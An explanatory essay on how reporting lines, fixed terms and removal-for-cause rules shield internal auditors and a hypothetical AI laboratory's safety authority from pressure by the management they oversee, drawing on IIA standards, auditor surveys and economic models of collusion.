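# Reporting lines that shield a safety authority from the management it oversees

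## What a reporting line controls

A reporting line determines who in an organisation directs an officer, appraises and pays them, can remove them, and receives their reports. For most employees, one boss does all of this. The reporting line becomes a design problem when the officer's job is to check the boss, as it is for internal auditors, bank risk officers, and the inspectors general who audit and investigate US government agencies. The general term for such a person or office is an overseer.

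A safety authority is an overseer that judges whether the organisation's work is safe and, in some designs, can stop that work. It checks management, meaning the chief executive, director-general or agency head and the executives below. A governing body sits above management. In a company this is the board of directors, which usually leaves the supervision of auditors to an audit committee made up mostly of outside directors. In an international organisation it is a council of representatives from the member states.

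Whoever controls an overseer's salary and career has some hold over them. Management co-optation occurs when an overseer comes to serve the wishes of the management it checks, whether through threat, reward, dependence or a shared outlook. Organisations have tried three main protections against it: having the overseer answer only to the governing body, splitting the reporting line between the governing body and management, or giving the overseer a fixed term and restricting dismissal. AI companies that police their own safety now face the same choice, as would a laboratory run jointly by several states.

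### Eight powers in one line

Each line on an organisation chart joins a box to the one above it, but that single line stands for several powers. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, promotes a governance diagram called the Three Lines Model. In the version in the IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024), one kind of arrow running down from the governing body is labelled "delegation, direction, resources, oversight". A different person could hold each of these four powers.

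An invented example makes the powers easier to separate. Suppose that twelve states found a joint AI laboratory. A council of their representatives governs it and meets four times a year, while a director-general runs it from day to day. A safety authority with a staff of thirty examines the laboratory's models, and its head can halt a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns. A halt is expensive because the chips stand idle, and it delays the schedule, which the director-general then has to explain to twelve governments. Each part of this arrangement has a real counterpart.

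Eight powers over the safety authority matter in this laboratory, and the first is appointment. A director-general who chooses the head can choose someone agreeable, and may never need to apply pressure afterwards. Pay works more slowly. The director-general could withhold the head's rise in any year when the authority ordered an awkward halt. A manager can then justify that decision in an appraisal by recording the halt as poor judgement. The IIA's guide to *Standard 1110*, which newer standards have since replaced, describes a milder version of the problem, in which auditors may hesitate to report bad results if their ratings or bonuses depend heavily on satisfaction surveys from the people they audit.

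Boeing managers kept some influence over the pay of employees who do safety work for the regulator, even after the company reformed their reporting line. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect and approve work on its behalf, and Boeing restructured the management of their unit to make them more independent. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, from February 2024, found fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation than before, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. This finding shows that retaliation was possible, which is weaker evidence than a count of cases, but the possibility alone may affect an employee who knows about it.

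Control of budget and staff lets management weaken the authority without acting against its head. The director-general could leave posts vacant or refuse the computing time that safety tests need. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) list a budget too small for an audit function's duties as a possible impairment of its independence. Management can also weaken the authority more subtly by controlling its access to information. If test logs arrive late or incomplete, the authority lacks solid evidence for an objection. Management can also declare a subject closed to review. The Wisconsin School of Business's *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings* describes a survey of about 500 North American heads of internal audit by Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller of Deloitte. Some 49% reported being directed not to audit high-risk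 areas.

A director-general who sees the safety authority's draft report first could also soften a sentence, or hold the report back until the training run has finished. IIA-Australia's *Chief Audit Executive Roadblocks* (2026) lists both filtered messages to the audit committee and altered audit reports among the ways managers interfere. The power of dismissal is the bluntest of the eight, and the threat alone can have most of the effect. The last power is influence over the next job of the authority's head, who will need other work one day. The director-general may be able to offer a senior post in the laboratory or decline to give a reference. It is hard to write a rule against this influence because nobody has to state the offer or the threat.

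Managers appear to use informal sanctions far more often than formal ones. Rittenberg, in *Ethics and Pressure*, analysed a 2015 world survey that asked internal auditors what had happened when they or their teams stood their ground. Exclusion from meetings was the most common consequence, at 33%, followed by lost opportunities at 18%. Budget cuts were at 4%, and demotions and pay cuts at 1% each. The survey may understate formal sanctions, because an auditor who lost the job and left the profession would probably not have filled it in, and one who gave in to a threatened pay cut would have no pay cut to report. Still, a charter that protects the overseer's salary but not their access to meetings would miss the most common reprisal in the survey.

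### Functional and administrative, direct and dual

Internal auditors distinguish between functional and administrative reporting. Functional reporting governs the audit mandate, the plan, the findings, and the appointment and removal of the person in charge. Administrative reporting governs daily matters such as expenses, personnel procedures and office support. Audit heads often report to different people for each. In the IIA's *Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), a North American survey from late 2025, 85% of respondents said the audit head reported functionally to a board, audit committee or similar body, but only 4% said the audit head reported there administratively. The administrative line ran to the finance chief in 38% of organisations and to the chief executive or an equivalent in 35%.

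The line between functional and administrative reporting is less settled than the definitions suggest. The IIA classifies appraisal differently in two current documents. In its survey report, it treats the audit head's appraisal and pay as functional matters. In its standards, it lists performance review and budget approval as examples of administrative responsibilities, yet separately expects the board to approve the budget and to give senior management "input" on appraisal and pay. Appraisal and pay are two of the easiest means of making an overseer more lenient. Knowing that an overseer "reports functionally to the board" doesn't reliably show who controls appraisal and pay, so the only safe course is to ask about each power separately.

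Direct reporting means the overseer answers only to the council, board or audit committee. Dual reporting means it also answers to management. A safety authority still reports directly if the director-general's office only does clerical work for it, such as booking flights and running payroll. The reporting becomes dual once the director-general has a say in the pay, appraisal or tenure of the authority's head. The IIA uses "direct" more loosely, for any functional line to the board, even where management sets the auditor's pay.

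There is a reasonable case for keeping a reporting line to management. The IIA recommended an administrative line to the chief executive because it gives the auditor seniority and keeps the audit office out of any department it audits. In the invented laboratory, a head who answered only to a council that met four times a year might hear about important decisions weeks after the director-general had taken them. The Chartered IIA, the British institute, however, accepts that dual lines are common but warns that people easily overstep them, and that independence can disappear while still seeming to exist on paper.

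Direct reporting moves the overseer's dependence up a level but does not end it. Rittenberg found that, among audit heads in the 2015 world survey who had felt pressure to change a finding, 38% named the chief executive as a source, 12% the board of directors and 6% the audit committee. A council of states that wanted its model on time could likewise put pressure on its safety authority.

### Fixed terms and removal for cause

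Removal for cause permits dismissal only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or incapacity. A non-renewable term is a fixed period of office that cannot be extended, so the holder has no reappointment to seek. Each is rather weak without the other. A seven-year term gives little protection if the director-general can end it at any time. An officer who is protected from dismissal may still spend the last two years of a renewable term trying to please whoever decides on the renewal.

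The Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) combine a long term of office with limits on removal. The commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and an ombudsman investigates complaints against public administration. The commission prefers a single term of at least seven years and asks that it outlast the appointing body's own mandate. It would allow removal only for forms of incapacity or misconduct set out in an exhaustive list, and only by a parliamentary majority at least as large as the one needed for election.

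Besides tenure, the commission's principles cover an ombudsman's rank and pay, access to documents, public reports, the right to recruit staff, and a budget that the state may not cut during the year unless it cuts other institutions' budgets too. The commission also mentions retirement compensation and bars incompatible outside work during the term, but it sets no limit on what an ombudsman may do afterwards.

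Tenure also protects a lazy or timid overseer as firmly as a brave one, and if management helped choose the overseer, it protects management's choice for seven years. The protection depends on the law behind it. Since 1914 US law has allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the dismissal was lawful and overturned a 1935 precedent, as reported in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Commissioners regulate outside companies, unlike an internal overseer, but the clause protecting them is of the same kind. The founders of a joint laboratory would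 have to decide which court, if any, could enforce their own clause.

Under each of the three protections, the invented laboratory might divide the eight powers as follows. "Protected fixed term" means a non-renewable term with removal only for cause. The dual column shows one of many plausible splits.

| Power | Direct reporting | Dual reporting | Protected fixed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the head | Council | Council, from the director-general's nominees | Council, once |
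| Setting pay | Council | Director-general, with council input | Council, once, for the whole term |
| Appraising work | Council | Director-general, with council input | Council, with no effect on tenure |
| Approving budget and staff | Council | Council, on the director-general's draft | Depends on the reporting line |
| Granting access to information | Council grants the right; the director-general's staff hold the files | Council grants the right; the director-general's staff hold the files | Depends on the reporting line |
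| Editing or delaying reports | Nobody in management | Director-general sees drafts first | Depends on the reporting line |
| Dismissing the head | Council, for any reason | Council, after hearing the director-general | Council, for listed causes only |
| Influencing the next job | Council for reappointment; director-general for posts in the laboratory | Council and director-general | No reappointment; director-general for posts in the laboratory |

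A fixed term does not determine whom the safety authority reports to, so a laboratory that adopts one must still choose between direct and dual reporting. Three cells in the last column depend on that choice. Access changes least across the columns because the people with the files work for the director-general, whoever the authority reports to.

### Silence as evidence

These arrangements should be judged by whether the overseer still objects when an objection seriously hurts management's interests. Small objections are weak evidence of independence. A safety authority that asks for better documentation twice a month but has never stopped a training run may be independent, or it may have learned which objections the director-general will tolerate.

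It is hard to tell from outside whether a reporting line is shielding the authority. If the authority halts nothing for two years, the runs may all have been safe, or the director-general may have fixed every problem in advance because a halt seemed likely, which would be the system working at its best. But the authority's head may also have been frightened, or may have come to see things as the director-general does. The public record looks the same in every case. Frequent objections are also ambiguous, since they could come from a brave overseer or from an unusually reckless management.

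Asking overseers about pressure in confidence helps only somewhat. In the 2015 world survey of about 10,000 internal auditors, 23% said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, 65% said this had never happened, and 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg treats the refusals as possible signs of intimidation and includes them, for a total of 34%. In China, including Taiwan and Hong Kong, 9% reported pressure and 26% declined to answer. Fear may well explain some of those refusals, but so could a stricter idea of confidentiality, and the survey cannot separate the two. Junior staff declined to answer more often than audit heads, at 14% compared with 5%.

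The wording and the sample seem to matter even more. In the world survey, 29% of audit heads reported pressure of this kind. In Rittenberg and Miller's North American survey, according to the Wisconsin School of Business, nearly 55% had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding. These figures are too far apart to establish how common pressure is, but they make it implausible that it is rare. ITWeb's *Protect internal auditors now* (2025) relays more recent reports, made to South Africa's institute of internal auditors, of victimisation, intimidation and demands to conceal critical findings.

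Both survey questions also cover only whether pressure occurred, not whether the auditor gave way. An auditor who has stopped writing awkward findings could truthfully answer "never", because management has nothing to suppress. Better evidence comes from the recorded outcomes of open disagreements between the overseer and management, such as a dismissal during an investigation. Comparing organisations that face similar dangers under different reporting lines can also help, provided that organisations that were already safer were not more likely to choose the stricter line.

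## Why an overseer gives way

An overseer who is neither corrupt nor timid may still keep quiet about a hazard because they benefit more from silence than from objecting. Economists have modeled this problem since the 1980s, mostly with companies in mind, and their models help separate what a reporting line can change from what it cannot. The models also show that an arrangement that makes overseers more willing to object can leave them less informed.

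### A supervisor between two parties

The basic model comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which appeared in a journal in 1986. In this model, a principal wants the work done well but cannot observe it, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. In the invented joint laboratory, the council is the principal, the director-general is the agent, and the safety authority is the supervisor.

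The agent's results depend on effort and on whether conditions made the work easy or hard. The agent knows the conditions, but the principal sees only the results. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, and can hide that proof but cannot forge it. If the work was hard, the agent wants the principal to see the proof, because it excuses a poor result. If the work was easy, the agent wants the supervisor to report finding nothing, because the agent can then make little effort and still collect pay meant for a difficult job. The agent gains enough from this to reward the supervisor for silence.

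Tirole's solution is for the principal to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay for silence. Suppose that hiding a flaw in a model is worth 50 to the director-general. If the council's reward for reporting is worth 40 to the authority's head, an offer of 45 beats it. Once the reward reaches 50, the director-general can no longer gain by outbidding the council. The council could also reduce the gain from hiding the flaw by tying less of the director-general's pay to the launch date, or it could make favours harder to deliver. All of these measures have drawbacks. For example, weaker incentives may reduce the director-general's effort, and a reward for every hazard reported may lead to reports of imaginary hazards. Tirole's model avoids false alarms only by assuming that the supervisor cannot forge proof, but many safety findings are matters of judgement.

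The reward for silence can be a career opening instead of money. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) applies Tirole's idea to a bank, where a trader may offer a risk manager such an opening in exchange for lax supervision. In the model, the trader proposes one of two assets and the risk manager approves or refuses. A public signal indicates which asset is likelier to succeed. The trader earns more if the riskier asset succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so the trader is tempted to propose it whatever the signal.

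Without side payments, an independent risk manager can restrain the trader merely by being likely to refuse. In an invented example, the signal is right 60% of the time and favours the safer asset. Success pays the trader 2 on the riskier asset and 1 on the safer one, and pays the risk manager 0.5 on either. Approval costs the risk manager an amount equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The risk manager therefore approves the safer asset 30% of the time and the riskier one 20% of the time. The trader follows the signal because proposing the safer asset has an expected payoff of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for the riskier one.

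Suppose the trader can offer a favour in return for approval. The best offer is worth 0.3, and it raises the chance of approval for the riskier asset from 20% to 50%. The trader's expected gain from proposing that asset, after paying for the favour, rises to 0.25, which is more than 0.18. The restraint disappears even though the risk manager's own pay is as neutral as before. Landier and colleagues show that this happens in a wider range of cases as the gap between the trader's gain and the risk manager's gain grows, because a trader with more at stake can offer more. Management may likewise make its most generous offers to a safety authority over the training runs that matter most.

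The bank Société Générale lost about €5 billion in January 2008 on trades made by Jérôme Kerviel. Landier and colleagues note that its internal inquiry mentioned collusion by an employee in the middle office, a support unit separate from the trading desk. Kerviel himself had worked in the back office before becoming a trader. His move shows that support staff could become traders, but not that anyone kept quiet in return for a trading job.

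Landier and colleagues also find a remedy in their model. The bank can charge the risk manager for approving an asset that goes against the signal, and a large enough charge always restores the restraint. The charge works less well when the signal is poor or when market prices understate the risk. A laboratory might do something similar by requiring the authority's head to sign and publish the reasons for approving a model that failed a test.

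An agent can also pay a supervisor not to look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model, with the agent paying in advance for the supervisor to stop monitoring. The principal can ignore the problem if supervision is likely to turn up information cheaply, but safety testing of a large AI model is seldom cheap. An overseer who skips an expensive test saves effort, avoids trouble and never has a finding to suppress. Managers put similar pressure on the North American audit heads they told to leave high-risk areas alone, though they used instructions instead of favours.

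### When objecting is worth the cost

A simple inequality brings these incentives together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. The overseer objects when

B > pL + R

B is the value the overseer puts on objecting. It may include professional pride, a legal duty, a reward from the council and the wish to avoid blame after an accident. The chance that objecting leads to dismissal is p, and the loss from dismissal is L. R is the value of the rewards the overseer gives up by objecting, such as a pay rise, continued invitations to meetings or a later job. B is 30 and L is 100 throughout.

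| Arrangement | p | R | Cost of objecting (pL + R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controls dismissal | 0.5 | 10 | 60 | Silence |
| A board controls dismissal | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | Objection |
| Protected term, with a management job to hope for afterwards | 0.02 | 30 | 32 | Silence |

Moving the power of dismissal from management to a board changes the result here because we assume the board is much less likely to punish an objection. If the probability of punishment, p, rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the overseer's expected loss from objecting would reach 30 and the overseer would have no reason to speak. An impatient council could easily be that likely to punish an objection, and there is experimental evidence that internal auditors can fear an audit committee too.

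The protected term cuts the expected loss from dismissal to only 2, but the overseer still stays silent because of the prospect of a later job at the laboratory. R would have to drop below 28 for the overseer to object. If a ban on later employment at the laboratory brought R back down to 10, the overseer would lose only 12 by objecting, the least under any arrangement considered here. The Venice Commission's principles for ombudsmen do not restrict later employment.

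The person in the post matters as well. L might be 20 for an official close to retirement with a secure pension. That official would lose 20 by objecting, even with management in control of dismissal, and so would speak. L might be 200 for a young specialist in a field with few employers, who would stay silent even under the board.

The inequality's simplifications probably make the overseer seem more willing to object than a real one would be. It treats a 10% chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10, but someone with a mortgage may fear the gamble more. It also allows only objection or silence, whereas a real overseer can write "could be strengthened" where the evidence supports "unsafe", which preserves some self-respect at little risk. Finally, it treats B and R as independent of the hazard, but a grave flaw gives the overseer more reason to object and management more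 reason to prevent the objection.

### What a strict overseer gets to know

An overseer also can't object to a hazard it doesn't know about. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make decisions, from real authority, the effective control over them. Real authority depends on who holds the information. If the safety authority can halt a training run but receives the alarming test results after the run has finished, it has only formal authority over that run. Similarly, Board Agenda's *How senior executives help boards form judgement* (2026) concludes from interviews with chairs and non-executive directors that warning signs often exist inside an organisation before its board sees them clearly.

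Management may have good reason to keep a strict overseer uninformed. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007) explains why with a model of a board that both advises and monitors a chief executive. Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the projects open to the company and, unless the board has learned it too, decides whether to share it. Next, the board gathers its own information and chooses how closely to monitor. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the project it prefers; otherwise, the chief executive picks one after hearing the board's advice.

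The chief executive in this model wants the board's advice but hates to lose control. Sharing information with the board improves its advice but also makes it better able to overrule the chief executive. More independent boards monitor harder, so the chief executive stops sharing once the board is independent enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chief executive values better advice at 10 and not being overruled at 40. Candour then benefits the chief executive only if it raises the chance of being overruled by less than 25 percentage points. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that monitors less, because the chief executive will tell it more.

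The model's assumptions limit how far it applies to a safety authority. Adams and Ferreira assume that the board cannot penalise a chief executive for withholding information, partly because directors spend little time in the company and may not know what to ask for. An authority with thirty full-time staff should know more. If those staff received test logs automatically, management would also have less discretion over what to share.

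The other assumption is that the chief executive values the advice. An authority that only says yes or no gives management little reason to volunteer information. This is perhaps the best argument for dual reporting, since an overseer who takes part in planning can help management avoid problems that would otherwise lead to objections. Adams and Ferreira suggest separating advice from monitoring instead. In a two-tier board system, as in Germany, one body can advise while the other monitors, and the chief executive can be frank with the adviser. A laboratory could copy this by giving the director-general separate safety advisers, though the frankness would presumably end if the advisers passed everything on to the authority.

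Survey evidence fits the model but does not settle the matter. For *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, Adams (2009) wrote to all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of listed Swedish companies in 2005 and received 628 replies. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in boardroom discussion, and those whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed. But directors may focus on monitoring because nobody consults them, in which case the lack of information came first. On average, the directors agreed that they received enough information from management, but directors cannot easily tell that a report is missing if management has never mentioned it.

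A strict board can also get better information than a friendly one if management needs its approval. *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024) models a chief executive who wants to expand the company too much and who, for novel projects, chooses what evidence to collect. Suppose a project's value to shareholders is equally likely to lie anywhere between −100 and 100, and the chief executive wants every project worth more than −40. The chief executive can commission a study that returns "good" for every project worth more than −40. These projects are worth 30 on average. A board that shares the shareholders' interests approves anything with a positive expected value, so it approves them all, including many that lose money.

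Now suppose a cautious board insists on an expected value of 50. The chief executive then has to commission a stricter study that returns "good" only for projects worth more than 0, because only then does the average value of projects rated "good" reach 50. As a result, the board approves exactly the novel projects that benefit shareholders. Demanding only 20 would change nothing, because the original study already meets that standard. But when the board can see a project's value for itself, as Gregor and Michaeli assume it can with routine projects, demanding 50 leads it to reject sound projects worth between 0 and 50.

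The two models disagree mainly because they assume different outcomes when the board remains unpersuaded. In Adams and Ferreira's model, an uninformed board is less likely to take over the decision, so secrecy helps the chief executive. In Gregor and Michaeli's, a project without convincing evidence does not go ahead. The default rule therefore matters for a safety authority. The director-general gains from keeping quiet if a training run continues until the authority halts it, but has to supply evidence if the run cannot begin without the authority's approval. Even then, management may choose tests that the AI model will only just pass.

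Independence may also reduce how much the overseer tells management. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models auditors and managers, and shows that when a manager has a strong incentive to inflate a report, a more independent auditor may give vaguer guidance about what it will accept. Vague guidance makes it harder for the manager to aim just above the limit, but in a laboratory it would also leave honest engineers unsure which safeguards to build.

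### Noticing and objecting together

A hazard leads to an objection only if the overseer notices it and speaks up. The chance of an objection is therefore the chance that the overseer notices the hazard times the chance that they object once they have noticed it, which gives a rough way to compare reporting lines. The figures below are again invented.

| Reporting line | Chance of noticing | Chance of objecting once noticed | Chance of an objection |
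|---|---|---|---|
| Dual reporting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Direct reporting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The overseer with two reporting lines notices 80 of 100 hazards and objects to 40. The overseer who answers only to the council notices 50 and objects to 45, so direct reporting produces only five more objections. Dual reporting would produce more if the overseer who answers only to the council noticed fewer than about 44 hazards and still objected to 90% of them, or if the overseer with two reporting lines objected to 57% of the hazards noticed instead of 50%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a safety authority, and comparisons of banks with different reporting lines offer only indirect evidence about them.

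Under direct reporting, raising the overseer's chance of noticing a hazard from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of an objection to 0.54, while making the overseer certain to object to any hazard it notices increases that chance only to 0.50. An overseer with the access that dual reporting gives and the willingness to object that direct reporting gives would object to 72 hazards in 100. Guaranteed access to files and meetings could therefore help an already independent authority more than further protection from dismissal.

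Multiplying the two chances assumes they are independent, which they may not be. An overseer who expects to give way has little reason to look hard, so fear can also lower the chance of noticing a hazard. The product also counts every hazard equally. An authority that objected to 45 trivial hazards and missed the serious ones would score better than one that caught the five worst.

### Friendship, loyalty and belief

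The inequality describes an overseer who weighs costs and benefits. It leaves out shared training, loyalty, friendship and belief in the project, which can take effect without a threat or a reward. Research on company boards suggests that personal ties matter even where formal independence looks complete. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, found that 87% of the boards they studied were independent by the usual financial and family tests, but only 62% were once social ties were also counted. These ties included a shared university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry. Boards that were independent in both senses paid chief executives less and linked their pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

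Those results are correlations, and a board willing to appoint strangers may also differ from the rest in other ways. The results still pose a problem for any technical overseer, because the list includes a shared discipline and industry, and an authority can hardly judge AI models without recruiting people who trained alongside those building them.

The kind of tie seems to matter. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, studied US-listed companies from 2004 to 2008. Where audit committee members had friendship ties to the chief executive, companies bought fewer audit services and managed their reported earnings more, and outside auditors were less likely to report weaknesses in internal controls. The study found no such harm from ties formed through advice networks. If that distinction holds inside a laboratory, the authority's staff could work closely with engineers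 without much danger, but going on holiday with the director-general would be riskier.

Friendly ties may even improve the flow of information, as Adams and Ferreira's model would suggest. Adams cites research by Schmidt in which takeovers brought higher returns when directors had social ties to the chief executive and the company particularly needed advice. *External Networking*, however, reports that companies with many connections between chief executive and directors made takeover bids that destroyed $473 million of shareholder value on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. The damage was concentrated in companies with weak shareholder rights, so strong controls elsewhere may partly make up for a board too close to management.

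Belief in the project can directly lower B, the value an overseer places on objecting. An overseer who thinks that the laboratory's model will cure diseases, and that a delay would lead to deaths, may value objecting to an ambiguous test result at only 15. Objecting costs 20 under the board-controlled arrangement, so this overseer stays silent there too. The same belief may also make the overseer less likely to notice a problem, because an ambiguous result looks harmless to someone who expects the model to be safe. Stronger protection from dismissal would do little to make an overseer object if they sincerely agree with management.

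## How internal auditors report directly to an audit committee

Reporting to a board helps an overseer only if the board is less likely than management to punish it for objecting. Internal auditing is a good case for checking this because the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has set out the reporting line in detail and researchers have asked thousands of auditors about the pressure they face.

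The current rules are the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in force since January 2025. *Standards Update Mapping new to old* quotes the previous edition, under which an audit head could get the necessary access to the board and senior management "through a dual-reporting relationship". The new edition calls for a "direct reporting relationship" with the board. But management keeps the administrative reporting line and much of the say over pay, so most audit heads still have two bosses.

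### What the board decides

The charter sets out what the auditors may examine, whom they report to and what support management owes them. The audit head drafts it and the board approves it. The board also approves the audit plan, the budget and the plan for staff and other resources. It authorises the appointment and removal of the audit head, but doesn't approve the audit head's pay.

| Matter | Board | Senior management |
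|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the audit head | Authorises | Gives the board input |
| Audit head's pay and appraisal | Gives management input | Asks for the board's input and runs the process |
| Charter | Approves | Gives input |
| Audit plan, budget and staffing | Approves | Works with the board to provide enough resources |
| Access to records and people | Works with management to secure it | Works with the board to secure it |
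| Audit results | Receives them | Receives them too |
| Outside assessment of the audit function | Receives the full results straight from the assessor | Reviews the results |

A chief executive who can't dismiss an auditor can still give one a poor appraisal every year. The board may see only the finished appraisal and have no obvious reason to question it. Simon Nyazenga, an audit executive in Zimbabwe whom Rittenberg quotes, observes that management usually writes the appraisal and the audit committee usually accepts it.

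The board should also meet the audit head without senior management in the room. The IIA expects this at least once a year and considers quarterly meetings better practice. But it also expects the audit head to tell senior management about these conversations, unless that would be inappropriate, for example because they concern a senior manager's misconduct. This exception is sensible, but if the audit head normally mentions every private meeting, an executive who discovers an unmentioned one may be able to guess what it was about.

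If the audit head and management can't agree on a finding or on the scope of an audit, the audit head must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to step in. The IIA advises the audit head to discuss the matter with management first, so that the board gets an accurate account of management's view. This is fair to managers, since they are sometimes right, but it also gives them time to influence the board before the audit head reports.

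Two further duties are meant to expose interference. The audit head must confirm to the board every year that the audit function is independent and describe any incident that may have impaired its independence. An outside assessor must also examine the function at least once every five years, although an independently checked self-assessment is allowed instead. The yearly confirmation depends on the candour of the audit head, who may be under pressure. An outside assessor is less exposed to that pressure but may not examine the function until long after the interference.

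### Waivers and missing boards

The IIA calls the board's duties "essential conditions", but the board, management and the audit head can agree to waive them. For example, if a chief executive wants to choose the next audit head alone, and the board and the current audit head agree, the audit head records why the board's authorisation is unnecessary and what will compensate for its absence, such as an interview with the chair of the audit committee. The audit function can still claim to conform with the standards.

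An audit head who objects can conclude that the function no longer conforms. The audit head then records why the board or management won't meet the condition, shares the record with both, and makes it available to the outside assessor. This takes some courage when management controls the audit head's pay and appraisal.

Management needs the board's agreement to waive a condition, and every waiver should be recorded in writing. Waivers also help small organisations that can't meet every condition. The risk of an unjustified waiver is greatest where the board is already passive, because the audit head is the only other person who can refuse it.

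The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) first proposed stricter standards, in a public draft that stated what boards "must" do, according to its *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024). Of the 205 people who gave a view on the principle that the board authorises internal audit, 34% disagreed, among the highest levels of disagreement for any of the 15 principles. Many objected that an audit head cannot control what a board does. The IIA then turned the board's duties into essential conditions and addressed the binding requirements to the audit head.

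The objection is reasonable. The IIA sets rules for auditors and has no power over company directors, so a "must" addressed to a board would have been hard to enforce. A professional standard therefore can't protect an overseer from an unwilling board. A joint laboratory would have to put the council's duties into its founding treaty, and an AI company that only adopted the IIA's standards for its safety staff would also adopt the waiver.

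The other weak point is the definition of "board". It normally means a board of directors, an audit committee or another body with authority over governance. Where no such body exists, the IIA allows it to mean whoever acts as the highest governing authority, and its examples include the head of the organisation and senior management. An audit head could then describe reporting to the chief executive as reporting to the board. The chief executive could approve the audit plan and attend the private meeting that is supposed to take place "without senior management present".

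The IIA doesn't treat this arrangement as fully independent. If an organisation's structure limits the auditors' independence, the audit head must document the limits and any safeguards. In its notes on government bodies, the IIA concedes that some common arrangements fail its independence requirements, and it recommends an audit committee of members of the public who are independent of management. An auditor's independence therefore depends partly on who sits on the board.

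### Who holds the lines in practice

The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 audit heads during the first year of the new standards. About 94% worked in organisations with an audit committee, board or similar body, so few would need to treat the chief executive as the board. The problem is more likely in government and other public bodies, where only 67% of audit heads reported functionally to a board or committee and about a quarter to a chief executive, president or political authority.

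The administrative line varies much more than the functional one. The survey puts financial firms in a group of their own, whoever owns them.

| Sector | Functional line to a board or committee | Administrative line to chief executive or equivalent | Administrative line to finance chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 95% | 47% | 21% |
| Publicly traded companies | 95% | 9% | 78% |
| Privately held companies | 83% | 7% | 65% |
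| Nonprofits | 79% | 27% | 33% |
| Public sector | 67% | 60% | 9% |
| All respondents | 85% | 35% | 38% |

The figures for privately held companies and nonprofits rest on only about 30 answers each, and the figure for publicly traded companies rests on about 100. The IIA prefers that the audit head report administratively to the chief executive. It warns that independence may suffer when auditors examine an activity run by another executive to whom the audit head reports administratively, such as when an audit head who reports to the finance chief audits the treasury. This arrangement appears to be normal in publicly traded companies, where 78% of audit heads report administratively to the finance chief and financial reporting takes up 34% of their audit plans, more than any other subject.

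A functional reporting line to the board may also give the board less power over the audit head than the line's definition implies. Rittenberg's 2015 world survey covered reporting, appointment and appraisal separately. In North America, 80% of audit heads reported functionally to a board or audit committee. The board or committee made the final decision on the audit head's appointment in 61% of cases and had ultimate responsibility for the appraisal in only 38%. Worldwide, boards and managers each had responsibility for the appraisal in 49% of cases. Boards may have taken back some of these powers since 2015, but the 2025 survey didn't cover them separately.

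In the 2025 survey, 52% of audit heads said that their committee met more than four times a year, and 89% had attended every meeting in the past 12 months. Attendance is weaker evidence of direct reporting than a private session would be, because the executives whose work is under discussion are often in the room too.

Many audit heads also run functions that an auditor ought to check. Some 86% had responsibilities outside internal audit, including enterprise risk management (34%) and compliance (27%). In publicly traded companies, 80% were responsible for the programme that tests financial controls under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The IIA permits such roles if the charter documents the safeguards and somebody else audits those areas. An extra role can give audit heads rank and information, but it also makes them managers whose own work needs oversight. A laboratory that asked the head of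 its safety authority to run the engineers' safety programme would create the same conflict.

### Budgets under a board's approval

Board approval of the audit budget didn't stop cuts in 2025. The Internal Audit Foundation found that the share of audit functions with a smaller budget than a year earlier rose from 11% to 19%, while the share with a larger one fell from 34% to 23%. The share that cut staff rose from 11% to 18%. The share of audit heads who thought they had too little funding for their duties rose from 22% to 30%.

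Organisations that are short of money cut many departments, so these figures don't show that managers were punishing auditors. They suggest, though, that the functional line explains little about which audit departments lose funding. In both financial firms and publicly traded companies, 95% of audit heads reported functionally to a board or committee, but only 9% of the financial firms cut the audit budget, compared with 22% of the publicly traded companies. Bank supervisors expect banks to maintain a strong audit function, and that expectation may protect a budget better than the board's approval does.

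Audit functions that are closer to the organisation's strategy also seem to get more money. Of the audit heads who considered their work fully or almost fully aligned with the strategic plan, 59% had mostly or completely sufficient funding, compared with 29% of those who considered it only somewhat aligned. The Internal Audit Foundation advises audit heads to make the link to strategy visible. This may be good advice for auditors, who can reasonably spend more time on the projects that matter most to the organisation, but it's more worrying for a safety authority. If the strategy is to launch a model quickly, the authority could improve its funding by doing more to help the launch. It's unclear from the survey which came first, since a well-funded team may find it easier to cover the strategic plan.

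### Pressure on audit heads

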